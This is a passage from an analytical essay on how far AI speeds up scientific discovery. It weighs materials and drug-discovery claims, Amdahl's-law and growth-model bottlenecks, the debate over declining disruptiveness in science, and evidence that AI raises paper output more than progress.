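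In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the crystals predicted by DeepMind's GNoME included compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many are minor variations on known crystals, and some contain radioactive elements too scarce to be of much use. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of crystals that other laboratories had made. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a material. GNoME produced a long list of promising candidates, but chemists do not usually call a candidate a material until someone has made it and found out what it can do.

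The disagreement over the A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, is more serious because it concerns what the robots made. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempts. The system identified each product by firing X-rays at the powder and comparing the resulting pattern with the predicted one.

Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought the product was probably a known compound in about two-thirds of the claimed successes. The program had predicted that two kinds of metal atom would occupy separate places in a regular pattern, but they were probably mixed at random. The two versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the automatic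 analysis did not properly account for the mixed one.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, agreed that a person could have analysed the data better, but said the purpose was to show what a laboratory could do without people. This defence has some merit, because the robots did mix, heat and measure powders around the clock. But the main claim was that the lab had made new compounds, and it failed at identifying what it had made, a problem that faster robots would not have solved.

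### General models in the laboratory

Frontier models have a much shorter record in the laboratory than in mathematics. One of the better-documented results came in February 2026, when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply, using a mixture of chemicals and cell parts instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose each new round of mixtures based on the robots' results from earlier rounds. After testing more than 36,000 different mixtures, the companies reported a cost about 40 percent below the previous best.

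People designed the automated system, prepared the chemicals and fixed problems. They also chose a task that suits AI unusually well, because the protein glows, which lets an instrument measure success within hours. The recipe may not work as well for other proteins. It is a useful improvement to a known process, but biologists learned nothing fundamental from it. No laboratory result from a general model yet compares with AlphaFold, let alone the proofs of November 2026.

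### An AI-designed drug reaches its final trial

Drugs take the longest to check. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is probably the furthest along in development of the AI-designed drugs with a new target. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis.

Insilico first used AI to search biological data and research papers for proteins that might drive the scarring, and chose one named TNIK. Generative AI specialised for chemistry then proposed molecules that could block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them before choosing one, about 18 months after the project began. Drug companies often need several years and hundreds or thousands of molecules to reach that point.

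The drug then entered the usual sequence of trials, in which Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it on many more patients. In the Phase 2 trial, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Only 18 patients took that dose, and the uncertainty ranges of the two groups overlap. The result justified a larger trial but did not prove that the drug works.

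The first patient in that trial received a dose on September 9, 2026, according to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. AI may have saved years in choosing the molecule, but it has so far done little to shorten the trials.

For AI-derived drugs as a group, the most widely cited figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*

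| Trial phase | AI-derived drugs that succeeded | Success rate | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | About the same |
| Phase 3 | Too few to calculate | – | – |

AI seems to be good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body. It has not yet been shown to be better at choosing which biological process to interfere with. Phase 2 trials mostly test that choice, and most drugs fail at that stage. But with only ten drugs, the true Phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The group also includes old drugs for which AI only suggested a new use, and those are more likely to be safe.

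### Which large claims have held up

AI has solved major open problems in mathematics, years before most experts expected it to. AlphaFold has mostly lived up to the claims made for it, at least for the shapes of single proteins, and so has DeepMind's hurricane model. The claims that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and that the A-Lab had made new compounds clearly did not hold up. In both cases, someone announced a discovery before anyone had checked whether it was new.

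GNoME's predicted crystals are largely untested, and so is the claim that AI finds better drugs rather than just finding drugs faster. Nobody can test Amodei's forecast for biology until powerful AI arrives.

AlphaFold, the hurricane model and GNoME are specialised systems that learned largely from publicly funded data. So far, the discoveries that only frontier models have made are nearly all in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These discoveries are remarkable, but they are in the fields where researchers need the least equipment and a computer can check an answer within a day.

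## Whether thinking or experiment holds science back

AI's discoveries are concentrated in mathematics, which fits the view that experiments hold back most other sciences. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists did not detect any until 2015, because it took that long to build a sensitive enough instrument, and better theorists could hardly have helped. CRISPR may be a counterexample, since Amodei thinks cleverer biologists could have seen its use years earlier.

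Most research needs both thinking and experiments, and people disagree about which is scarcer. If good reasoning is scarce, cheap AI should speed up nearly all research. If experiments, materials, data or official permissions are scarce, AI will speed up only part of the work, and extra money may do more good in laboratories than in data centres.

### How much faster a project can go

In a hypothetical ten-year project, scientists spend six years reading, planning and analysing results, and four years running experiments. If AI does the reasoning 100 times faster, those six years shrink to about three weeks. The experiments still take four years, so the whole project goes about 2.5 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would save only another three weeks.

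AI could do much more by making some of the experiments unnecessary. If reasoning takes a share s of the time, AI makes it k times faster, and scientists need only a fraction f of the experiments, then

speed-up = 1 / (s/k + (1 − s) × f)

When f = 1, this is what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The table uses s = 0.6, as in the example.

| Experiments still needed | Speed-up if reasoning is 100 times faster | Speed-up if reasoning is infinitely fast |
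|---|---|---|
| All | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| Half | 4.9 | 5 |
| A quarter | 9.4 | 10 |
| A tenth | 22 | 25 |

To achieve the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects in biology, AI would have to eliminate about three-quarters of the experimental time in a project like this one. It might predict some results so well that nobody needs to measure them, as AlphaFold can for many protein shapes, or it might choose more informative experiments. Scientists can also save time by running many experiments at once, unless each depends on the result of the one before. But AI also adds laboratory work by producing more ideas to test. For example, chemists have made only a tiny fraction of the crystals that GNoME predicted.

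### Tasks that still need people

Economists have built the same idea into the ideas production function. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide research into many tasks, some of which machines can do. One of the three, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, later used a similar model to study individual fields. His key equation is

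Ż = ζ × Z^φ × [∫₀¹ r(j)^ρ dj]^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

- Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as how long people with heart disease live, and Ż is how fast it improves.
- r(j) is the output of research task j, and the integral adds up all the tasks.
- ρ (rho), which Jones writes as θ, sets the strength of the bottlenecks. The further it is below zero, the more the weakest tasks hold back the rest.
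- φ (phi) describes whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises, and ζ (zeta) is a constant.

Machines do a share γ (gamma) of the tasks, with an average productivity of M, and people do the others.

Suppose two tasks are equally important and ρ = −1. If each has an output of 1, progress is also 1. If a machine raises the output of one task to 1,000, progress rises only to 1.998, and even infinite output would raise it only to 2.

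Aghion and colleagues find that a single burst of automation raises the level of knowledge but normally leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, because the tasks that still need people then limit progress. Continuing automation can raise that rate. If machines take over 5 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With ρ = −1 and plenty of machines, halving the number of human tasks quadruples effective research effort, so automating 5 percent of them a year makes effort grow about 10 percent a year. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 3, knowledge would then grow about 3.4 percent a year without additional researchers.

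If machines took over every task, growth in this model could speed up without limit. Aghion and colleagues give three reasons that might not happen. AI may never manage some essential tasks. Good ideas may also become harder to find, and better AI would not necessarily fix that, because it could improve the search without changing what there is to find. Finally, laws of nature limit some tasks. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face firm physical limits on their efficiency.

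### Better machines or more tasks

Benjamin Jones calculates that a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress only 2.25 times faster if its machines became infinitely productive. He assumes that ρ = −1 and that a third of the budget goes on machines and other non-labour costs, roughly the share in rich countries. Removing a third of the burden makes progress 1.5 times faster, and spending the savings on people makes it 1.5 times faster again. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the others need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times faster.

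Amdahl's law leaves out the gain from spending the savings on more experiments. Suppose reasoning took 60 percent of the ten-year project's budget as well as its time, and AI made it instant and free. If the laboratory could use the savings to run 2.5 times as many experiments at once, the project might go 6.25 times faster instead of 2.5. A chemist could get this extra speed by buying more robots, but more money would not help a biologist who has to wait for a mouse to age.

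AI has a much larger effect when it takes over work that people do now. If machines are infinitely productive, the greatest possible speed-up under the same assumptions is

1 / (2/3 × h)²

where h is the share of today's human research tasks that still need people. The limit is 4 if AI takes over a quarter of these tasks, 9 if it takes over half, and 225 if it takes over 90 percent. Even Amodei's "country of geniuses" would therefore fall just short of a tenfold speed-up if it could do only half of what human researchers do.

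These limits are very sensitive to ρ. If AI takes on half of the human tasks, the maximum speed-up is 27-fold with ρ = −0.5, compared with ninefold with ρ = −1. Jones takes the value −1 from an earlier study of hundreds of fields, which estimated it from differences between the people on research teams. Nobody knows whether the same value applies when the team includes AI.

He also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that a tool with one narrow use runs into bottlenecks, but weaker evidence that frontier models will, since they may take over many different tasks.

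Forecasts for the whole economy depend on the same question. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) models the automation of both research and ordinary production. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

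*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of this disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones expects people to keep deciding which hypotheses to test, and thinks growth will speed up only after AI has removed the vast majority of the bottlenecks. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) agrees with him. But if AI learns to choose hypotheses well, science will no longer depend on people for that important task.

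### How much of research is reasoning

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett looked at 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that only six, such as writing papers and grant applications, need reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies.

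If AI took over those six tasks and all 14 counted equally, the formula above would give a maximum speed-up of about 7. If it took over ten, the maximum would be about 28. Six is probably too low now, because Kratsios reports that AI agents can analyse experimental data and operate laboratory equipment without human intervention. Directing a study also doesn't require physical ability if other people or robots do the physical work.

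Erdil and Barnett argue more broadly that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs. American labour productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D and about the same to public R&D, which together make up roughly 20 percent of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth much more than automating research.

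The 20 percent is probably too low, because some of the extra capital was a result of research. Companies buy more machines when better technology makes those machines more profitable. In a standard growth model where the owners of capital receive a third of income, each point of growth in total factor productivity eventually adds 1.5 points to labour productivity growth. On that basis, R&D accounts for about 30 percent of the growth. Other causes still account for most of it, so the main argument still holds.

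This argument is about where AI will create the most value and revenue, though, and AI could double the pace of science even if most of the money came from office work. The argument does suggest that AI companies will build mainly for office work, since they will earn the most there. Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to help science mainly by automating other jobs, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need.

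They find a similar bottleneck in AI research itself, which needs computing power for its experiments. Both the computing power used in those experiments and the efficiency of AI software have grown three- to fourfold a year. The similar growth rates may be a coincidence, but they could also mean that AI researchers cannot get far by thinking alone. If so, even AI that improves AI will eventually need more chips to keep making progress.

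### Two lists of limits

Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Kratsios borrows his phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" in the White House report but lists only three limits. The table matches each of Amodei's limits with its nearest equivalent in the report.

| Amodei's limit | Example | Kratsios's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Speed of physical processes |
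| Need for data | Physicists cannot test their theories without more accelerator data | Speed of feedback |
| Constraints from humans | Rules for clinical trials | Institutions |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead | None |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light | None |

They disagree more about what will remove the limits. Amodei thinks AI will increasingly find ways around them. It could invent laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, help build a bigger accelerator or improve the system of clinical trials. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply to his essay, a reader goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident a bottleneck is unavoidable when AI could put more thought into it than humanity has ever put into any topic.

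Kratsios has "no illusions" that AI will fix science by default and wants the government to change how it funds and regulates research. Amodei's view is more convincing for experimental methods, where a better idea can replace a slow test, than for institutions. An AI can design a shorter trial, but a regulator still has to accept it. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* predicts that new ideas will continue to face barriers when people try to put them into practice.

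### Clinical trials

Biology and regulation both slow clinical trials. Amodei blames much of their length on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so companies need huge studies to measure its benefits and side effects.

Basic statistics support him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's effect, a trial needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the effect relative to the normal variation between patients. That is 400 patients per group if d is 0.2, and 25 if d is 0.8. A trial of a drug that works four times as well therefore needs one-sixteenth as many patients, and doctors can recruit them much faster.

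But a better drug does not shorten every part of a trial. Researchers need five years to measure five-year survival. To be fairly sure that a side effect affects fewer than one person in 1,000, they need to see no cases of it in about 3,000 patients. COVID-19 vaccines got through in nine months partly because they worked so well and partly because so many people were catching the disease that differences between the groups soon appeared. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough, and that his forecast could come true if each drug took about a year. A year seems far too short for a drug meant to slow a disease that develops over decades, unless doctors can find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

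Suppose a drug takes five years to find and seven to test. If AI finds it in six months, patients get it after 7.5 years instead of 12, which is 1.6 times as fast. Rentosertib has followed this pattern so far, with a quick choice of molecule and then the usual sequence of trials.

AI could help more by reducing the number of failed trials. If one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval, raising that to one in five would produce twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, although each drug would still take seven years to test. AI would have to get better at choosing what a drug should act on. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, considers AI best at a later step, searching the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible druglike molecules for good candidates. The few AI-derived drugs that have reached Phase 2 have succeeded about as often as other drugs, so there is no sign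 yet of this gain.

### Automated laboratories

Robots can speed up experiments, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of how much scientists learn from them. GPT-5 and Ginkgo ran more than 36,000 tests, reported in February 2026, which produced one cheaper recipe for a protein. The A-Lab team claimed that its lab made about 2.4 new compounds a day, but the true rate was zero if critics are right that the lab misidentified them.

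When robots make materials faster, identifying what they have made can become the new bottleneck. Suppose a chemist takes one day to make a material and another to work out what it is. Robots that make it 20 times faster cut the total from two days to 1.05, so the work goes only 1.9 times faster. The laboratory also needs fast and reliable analysis to do much better.

The National Science Foundation is investing an initial $380 million in laboratories that researchers can program remotely, according to Kratsios. The Genesis Mission has also funded 14 projects on robotics and automated experiments. Kratsios imagines an AI hiring a laboratory over the internet and getting results within hours, making experiments as easy to order as computing time. He acknowledges that no mature version of this exists yet.

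More money alone may not be enough to speed up experiments. Kratsios blames mergers and offshoring among instrument makers for expensive products, poor software and data formats that tie laboratories to one supplier. Automation also helps some fields much more than others, because robots can test thousands of mixtures at once but cannot make a cell culture grow faster.

### Where the next dollar should go

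AI makes faster laboratories more valuable. Without AI, doubling the speed of the experiments in the ten-year project would save two years, making the project 1.25 times faster. If AI made reasoning 100 times faster, the project would take about four years, and doubling the speed of the experiments would save two of them, nearly doubling the project's speed. Improving the AI further at that point would save at most three weeks.

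The best use of money therefore depends on the field:

- In mathematics and much of computer science, where reasoning is most of the work, researchers may gain most from access to the best models. Private investors already pay to develop these.
- Where data are scarce, funders could pay for another archive like the Protein Data Bank.
- Where physical work is slow, the money should go to instruments, automated laboratories and the people who can build and repair them.
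- Where permission is the obstacle, more scientists and better models will both help little. Hiring more staff to review trials, or changing the rules, could do more at a modest cost.

Kratsios expects practical skills such as machining, soldering and welding to become scarcer relative to reasoning as AI improves. Rainer Weiss, who shared a Nobel Prize for the detection of gravitational waves, learned these skills as a laboratory technician after flunking out of university. Kratsios says they enabled Weiss to design and build the prototype of the detector.

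Training people like that and building laboratories for them takes years, while AI companies release better models every few months. Funders who wait until laboratories are clearly the bottleneck will be several years late. Anyone who believes Amodei's forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon therefore has an especially good reason to pay for experimental capacity now.

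## Whether more research output means more progress

If slow experiments hold science back, making the thinking easier may produce many more papers without many more discoveries. *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?* (Matthews, 2025) reports a calculation by the information scientist Vincent Larivière that the number of papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023. Research spending in the seven highest-spending countries rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021, according to *Could AI slow science?* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. It is much less clear whether discovery has kept up.

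### Eighteen times the effort

The best-known evidence of a slowdown comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by research effort, which they measure as spending adjusted for researchers' earnings.

Their most striking case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start, so research productivity had fallen by almost 7 percent a year. The economists found similar declines in the productivity of research on crop yields and medicine. For the whole American economy, they calculated that research effort must double every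 13 years just to keep growth steady.

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for 43 years, so chip researchers in 2014 were adding about three million times as many transistors a year as those in 1971. They did so with 18 times the effort, which means their productivity rose about 165,000-fold when measured in transistors added. Percentages are probably the better measure for economic growth, since an extra million transistors transformed a computer in 1980 and would make no difference today. It is less clear that they are right for science, because a cure for one disease is just as valuable when doctors can already cure another.

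Duplicated work can also lower research productivity, even if ideas are no harder to find. With λ = 0.75 in the ideas production function, an 18-fold increase in research effort raises effective effort by a factor of only 18^0.75, or about 8.7. Duplication would then account for a factor of about two in the productivity decline, and harder ideas for the remaining factor of 8.7.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection to the idea that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. New fields such as genetics and computer science keep opening up, each with easy discoveries of its own. That could explain why productivity falls within an old field without falling across science. However, the decline in productivity across the whole economy should already include the gains from new fields.

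### Do papers still break with the past?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in citations instead. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive Over Time* (2023), they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using a measure called the CD index. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the older work it drew on, presumably because it made that work obsolete. The formula is

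CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. If 50 later papers fall in the first group, 30 in the second and 20 in the third, the score is (50 − 30)/100 = 0.2. Scores run from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA gets 0.62.

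The average disruptiveness score of papers fell by around 90 percent between 1945 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the literature grew much larger, so they made up a smaller share of it.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) then found a problem in the data, which they described in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. A paper with no references has no B or R, so it gets a perfect score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The data included about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with perfect scores. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the original charts but not out of the averages. Most had no recorded references. When Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers and 100 such patents against the original documents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the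 databases had missed.

The databases miss fewer references in recent work, which alone can make the average score decline. Suppose every correctly recorded paper scores 0, but 20 percent of papers from 1950 and 2 percent from 2000 falsely score 1 because their references are missing. The average then falls from 0.20 to 0.02, a drop of 90 percent, even though scientists have become no less original. When Holst and colleagues removed the scores of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

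In August 2026, after three years of review, Nature published the critique together with a reply. Park, Leahey and Funk say they reran the analysis with their critics' data, exclusions and statistical model and still found a decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says the decline is as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. The three also found that a fifth of the items in their critics' data were non-research material such as obituaries and children's books, which naturally have no references.

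The comparison with Nobel laureates offers limited reassurance, because the index may barely distinguish their papers from ordinary ones. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), an earlier version of the reply, uses a model that accounts for papers without references and reports that the average score fell by only about 0.013 between 1945 and 1969. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the index does not count AlphaFold as disruptive.

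The measure has other weaknesses. Reference lists have grown longer, which lowers a paper's score because later authors have more chances to cite one of its references. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) corrected for this citation inflation and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist. For patents, the original data left out citations to anything granted before 1976. Macher, Rutzer and Weder restored them in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023), which reduced the average score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09. The average then fell only to 0.04 by 2005.

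Park, Leahey and Funk's best defence is that other methods give similar results. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with two co-authors, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Many of these studies use the same index or the same databases, so they may share the same errors. A few don't use citations at all. One of these analysed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others analysed the sound of Brazilian dance music or the features of mobile phones, so they are poor evidence about physics.

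Disruptiveness has probably declined somewhat, but the 90 percent figure is not credible. Even Holst's team does not claim that science has become more groundbreaking. Their university, VUB, quotes the team's leader as saying only that the original study is not a reliable basis for concluding that science has become less groundbreaking.

Other evidence does not depend on the index. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, and the scientists rated recent ones about as important as old ones. If they are right, science now uses far more researchers and money to produce breakthroughs of about the same importance.

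### What a slowdown would justify

Kratsios presents the slowdown as a reason to reform research funding, but it can just as easily be used to argue for a bigger budget. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) points out that his White House report cites the disputed 2023 study.

Spending and growth figures alone cannot show whether growth is slowing because ideas are getting harder to find or because research is becoming less effective for other reasons. In the ideas production function with β = 3, if knowledge grows 1 percent a year and research effort then stays flat for a decade, growth slows to about 0.77 percent as discovery gets harder. The remedy is more research effort, from people or AI. Growth would slow by the same amount if ideas got no harder to find but paperwork and cautious reviewers made research 2.6 percent less effective every year, and the remedy would then be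 reform.

There is evidence for both explanations. In favour of reform, 虎嗅网's *科学"大减速"* (2026), a Chinese article on the slowdown, reports that the median American scientist now wins a first major grant at 42, compared with 35 in the 1980s. Chip research supports the other explanation, because companies do most of it, without grant panels or federal paperwork, and their research productivity still fell to one-eighteenth of its old level.

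Donovan, who doubts that there is a slowdown, makes a related point in his November 2026 reply to Kratsios. The private sector now provides three of every four dollars spent on American research and development, and its share has risen greatly since the 1980s. A slowdown during that period would be a strange reason to give industry a larger role. This is a good reply to anyone who blames government funding alone, but it does not show that the agencies are blameless, because most private money goes to development, and the government still pays for much of the basic research that leads to breakthroughs.

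### The toll booth

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that science has slowed relative to the resources going into it, and think AI could make this worse. Between 1900 and 2015, the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold, while progress was constant or slowing by any measure they could find. They call this the "production-progress paradox." They argue that using AI to produce even more papers is like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

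Scientists' limited attention is part of what holds back progress. When thousands of papers appear in a field, researchers tend to keep citing the famous ones, and it is hard for an unusual idea to get noticed. Universities also reward people for the number of papers they publish, so few can spend years on a risky problem.

Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a month, ten of which contain an important idea, and its scientists can read all 100. AI then doubles the number of papers to 200, but only four of the additional 100 contain an important idea. If the scientists still read 100 papers, chosen at random, they will find an average of seven important ideas a month instead of ten.

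Some of the new papers will also be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor found that mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found none that had produced a clinically useful tool. Scientists have weak incentives to find such errors, whereas customers will usually complain to a company that sells faulty software.

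Their other concern is that AI might hold back understanding by helping scientists make good predictions from a bad theory, and so keep using it for longer. Astronomers once predicted the planets' movements accurately with a model that had the Earth at the centre, by adding more and more small corrections. They could have kept improving its predictions without discovering that the planets go round the Sun. Solving problems too quickly can also discourage people from studying a field. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that students stopped studying it, although many interesting questions remained.

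The best answer is that AI can also ease the bottleneck. In the example above, if AI reliably screened all 200 papers, scientists would find 14 important ideas instead of ten. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay describes AI as it was in July 2025, while the heads of AI companies are talking about much more capable systems. This objection has turned out to be largely right in mathematics, where AI has since proved famous conjectures. Those proofs are progress rather than mere production, and a computer can check them without waiting for a referee.

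Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematicians do not yet get most of what they want from a proof nobody understands. But AI can also help people read proofs. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger in fields such as medicine and social science, where no program can certify a result and a careless study looks much like a careful one. They use AI in their own research and want developers to build tools that find errors, the kind of AI that would prove their forecast wrong.

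### Successful scientists, narrower subjects

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on the direction of research. It covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to classify whether a paper's authors had used AI, based on its title and abstract, and checked the classifications against those of human experts. The model identified about 311,000 papers that had used AI, 0.75 percent of the total.

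Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. These differences may not all be due to AI, because ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The differences persisted when the team compared people with similar early careers, but the team acknowledges that it cannot fully establish cause and effect.

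Hao and colleagues measured how widely research ranged by using another language model to place each paper in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew equal-sized samples of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and measured how far each sample spread out from its centre. The spread of the AI papers was 4.63 percent smaller. They clustered in research areas with plenty of data, where AI works best.

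Papers that build on the same AI paper cite each other 22 percent less often than papers that build on the same conventional paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many people are working separately on popular problems instead of forming a new field together.

A narrowing of 4.63 percent is small, and it is a difference between two groups of papers rather than a change in science as a whole. If the AI papers add to the work scientists were already doing, science has not lost any subjects. The narrowing would matter more if scientists abandoned other subjects to use AI, which could happen if using it does bring them many more citations. Most of the AI papers used older methods that find patterns in data, so they are weak evidence about chatbots and agents.

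Other studies find that AI makes research more original. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared AI papers with other papers in a sample of over a million. They counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and widely cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the most creative tenth. Scientists who used existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem more often introduced new concepts. The two studies are compatible, since each AI paper can be more original than average even if AI papers together cover fewer subjects. This study needed ten years of citations for every paper, so it too is about AI from before ChatGPT.

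AI papers also had smaller teams, averaging 1.99 junior scientists compared with 2.89. If that is because AI now does some of the work that students used to learn from, the extra papers may mean fewer trained researchers later.

### Language models and the flood of manuscripts

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, examines how scientists' output changed when they began using chatbots. It covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, the researchers had a chatbot rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its wording with the originals. They then looked for authors whose newer abstracts had the same traces of AI, and compared those authors' output before and after they first used it with the output of similar authors who did not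 use it.

After adopting AI, researchers posted 36 percent more papers to the main archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 percent more to the one for biology, and 60 percent more to the one for social science. The gain was largest for people who probably speak English as a second language, reaching 89 percent in biology among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Some of this increase is real progress, because good research is more useful when researchers can describe it clearly to people in other countries.

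The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An author is counted as adopting AI from their first paper with traces of it, which can easily come at the start of a productive period that would have happened anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and in Anthropic's trial with social scientists, free access to a coding agent did not lead to more papers within six months.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that AI has made good writing a worse sign of good research. Papers with more complex language were more likely to be published in a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Editors and reviewers who used polished prose as a quick sign of care now have to read the argument itself, just as the number of papers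 is rising. Grant committees have a similar problem. Ding and colleagues cite a study which found that proposals written with AI were more likely to win NIH funding but less distinctive.

The evidence on what researchers read is more encouraging. Authors who adopted AI cited more books, newer work and slightly less famous papers. Narayanan and Kapoor had worried that AI would direct even more attention to well-known papers, but here it seems to have done the opposite.

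By November 2026, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had become an extreme case. It drew about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions, and its public list for 2027 showed 1,665. If the conference accepts 200 papers from either pool, the acceptance rate falls from 25 to 12 percent, and reviewers have to read twice as much to choose them. Submissions doubled even though the organisers had limited each author to five and required a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

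The committee's remark also shows why the increase in submissions is hard to interpret. If the problems are important and the proofs are correct, many of the new papers are genuine progress. The increase is probably a mixture of real results and papers that nobody needed. The videos test whether authors understand their own work, which a proof checker cannot do.

The comparison is clearer in software, where one can count both the work and the finished products. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

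Amdahl's law, from the previous section, can explain a gap of this size. If coding takes a share s of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times faster, and everything else takes as long as before, then

1 / (1 − s + s/2.8) = 1.3

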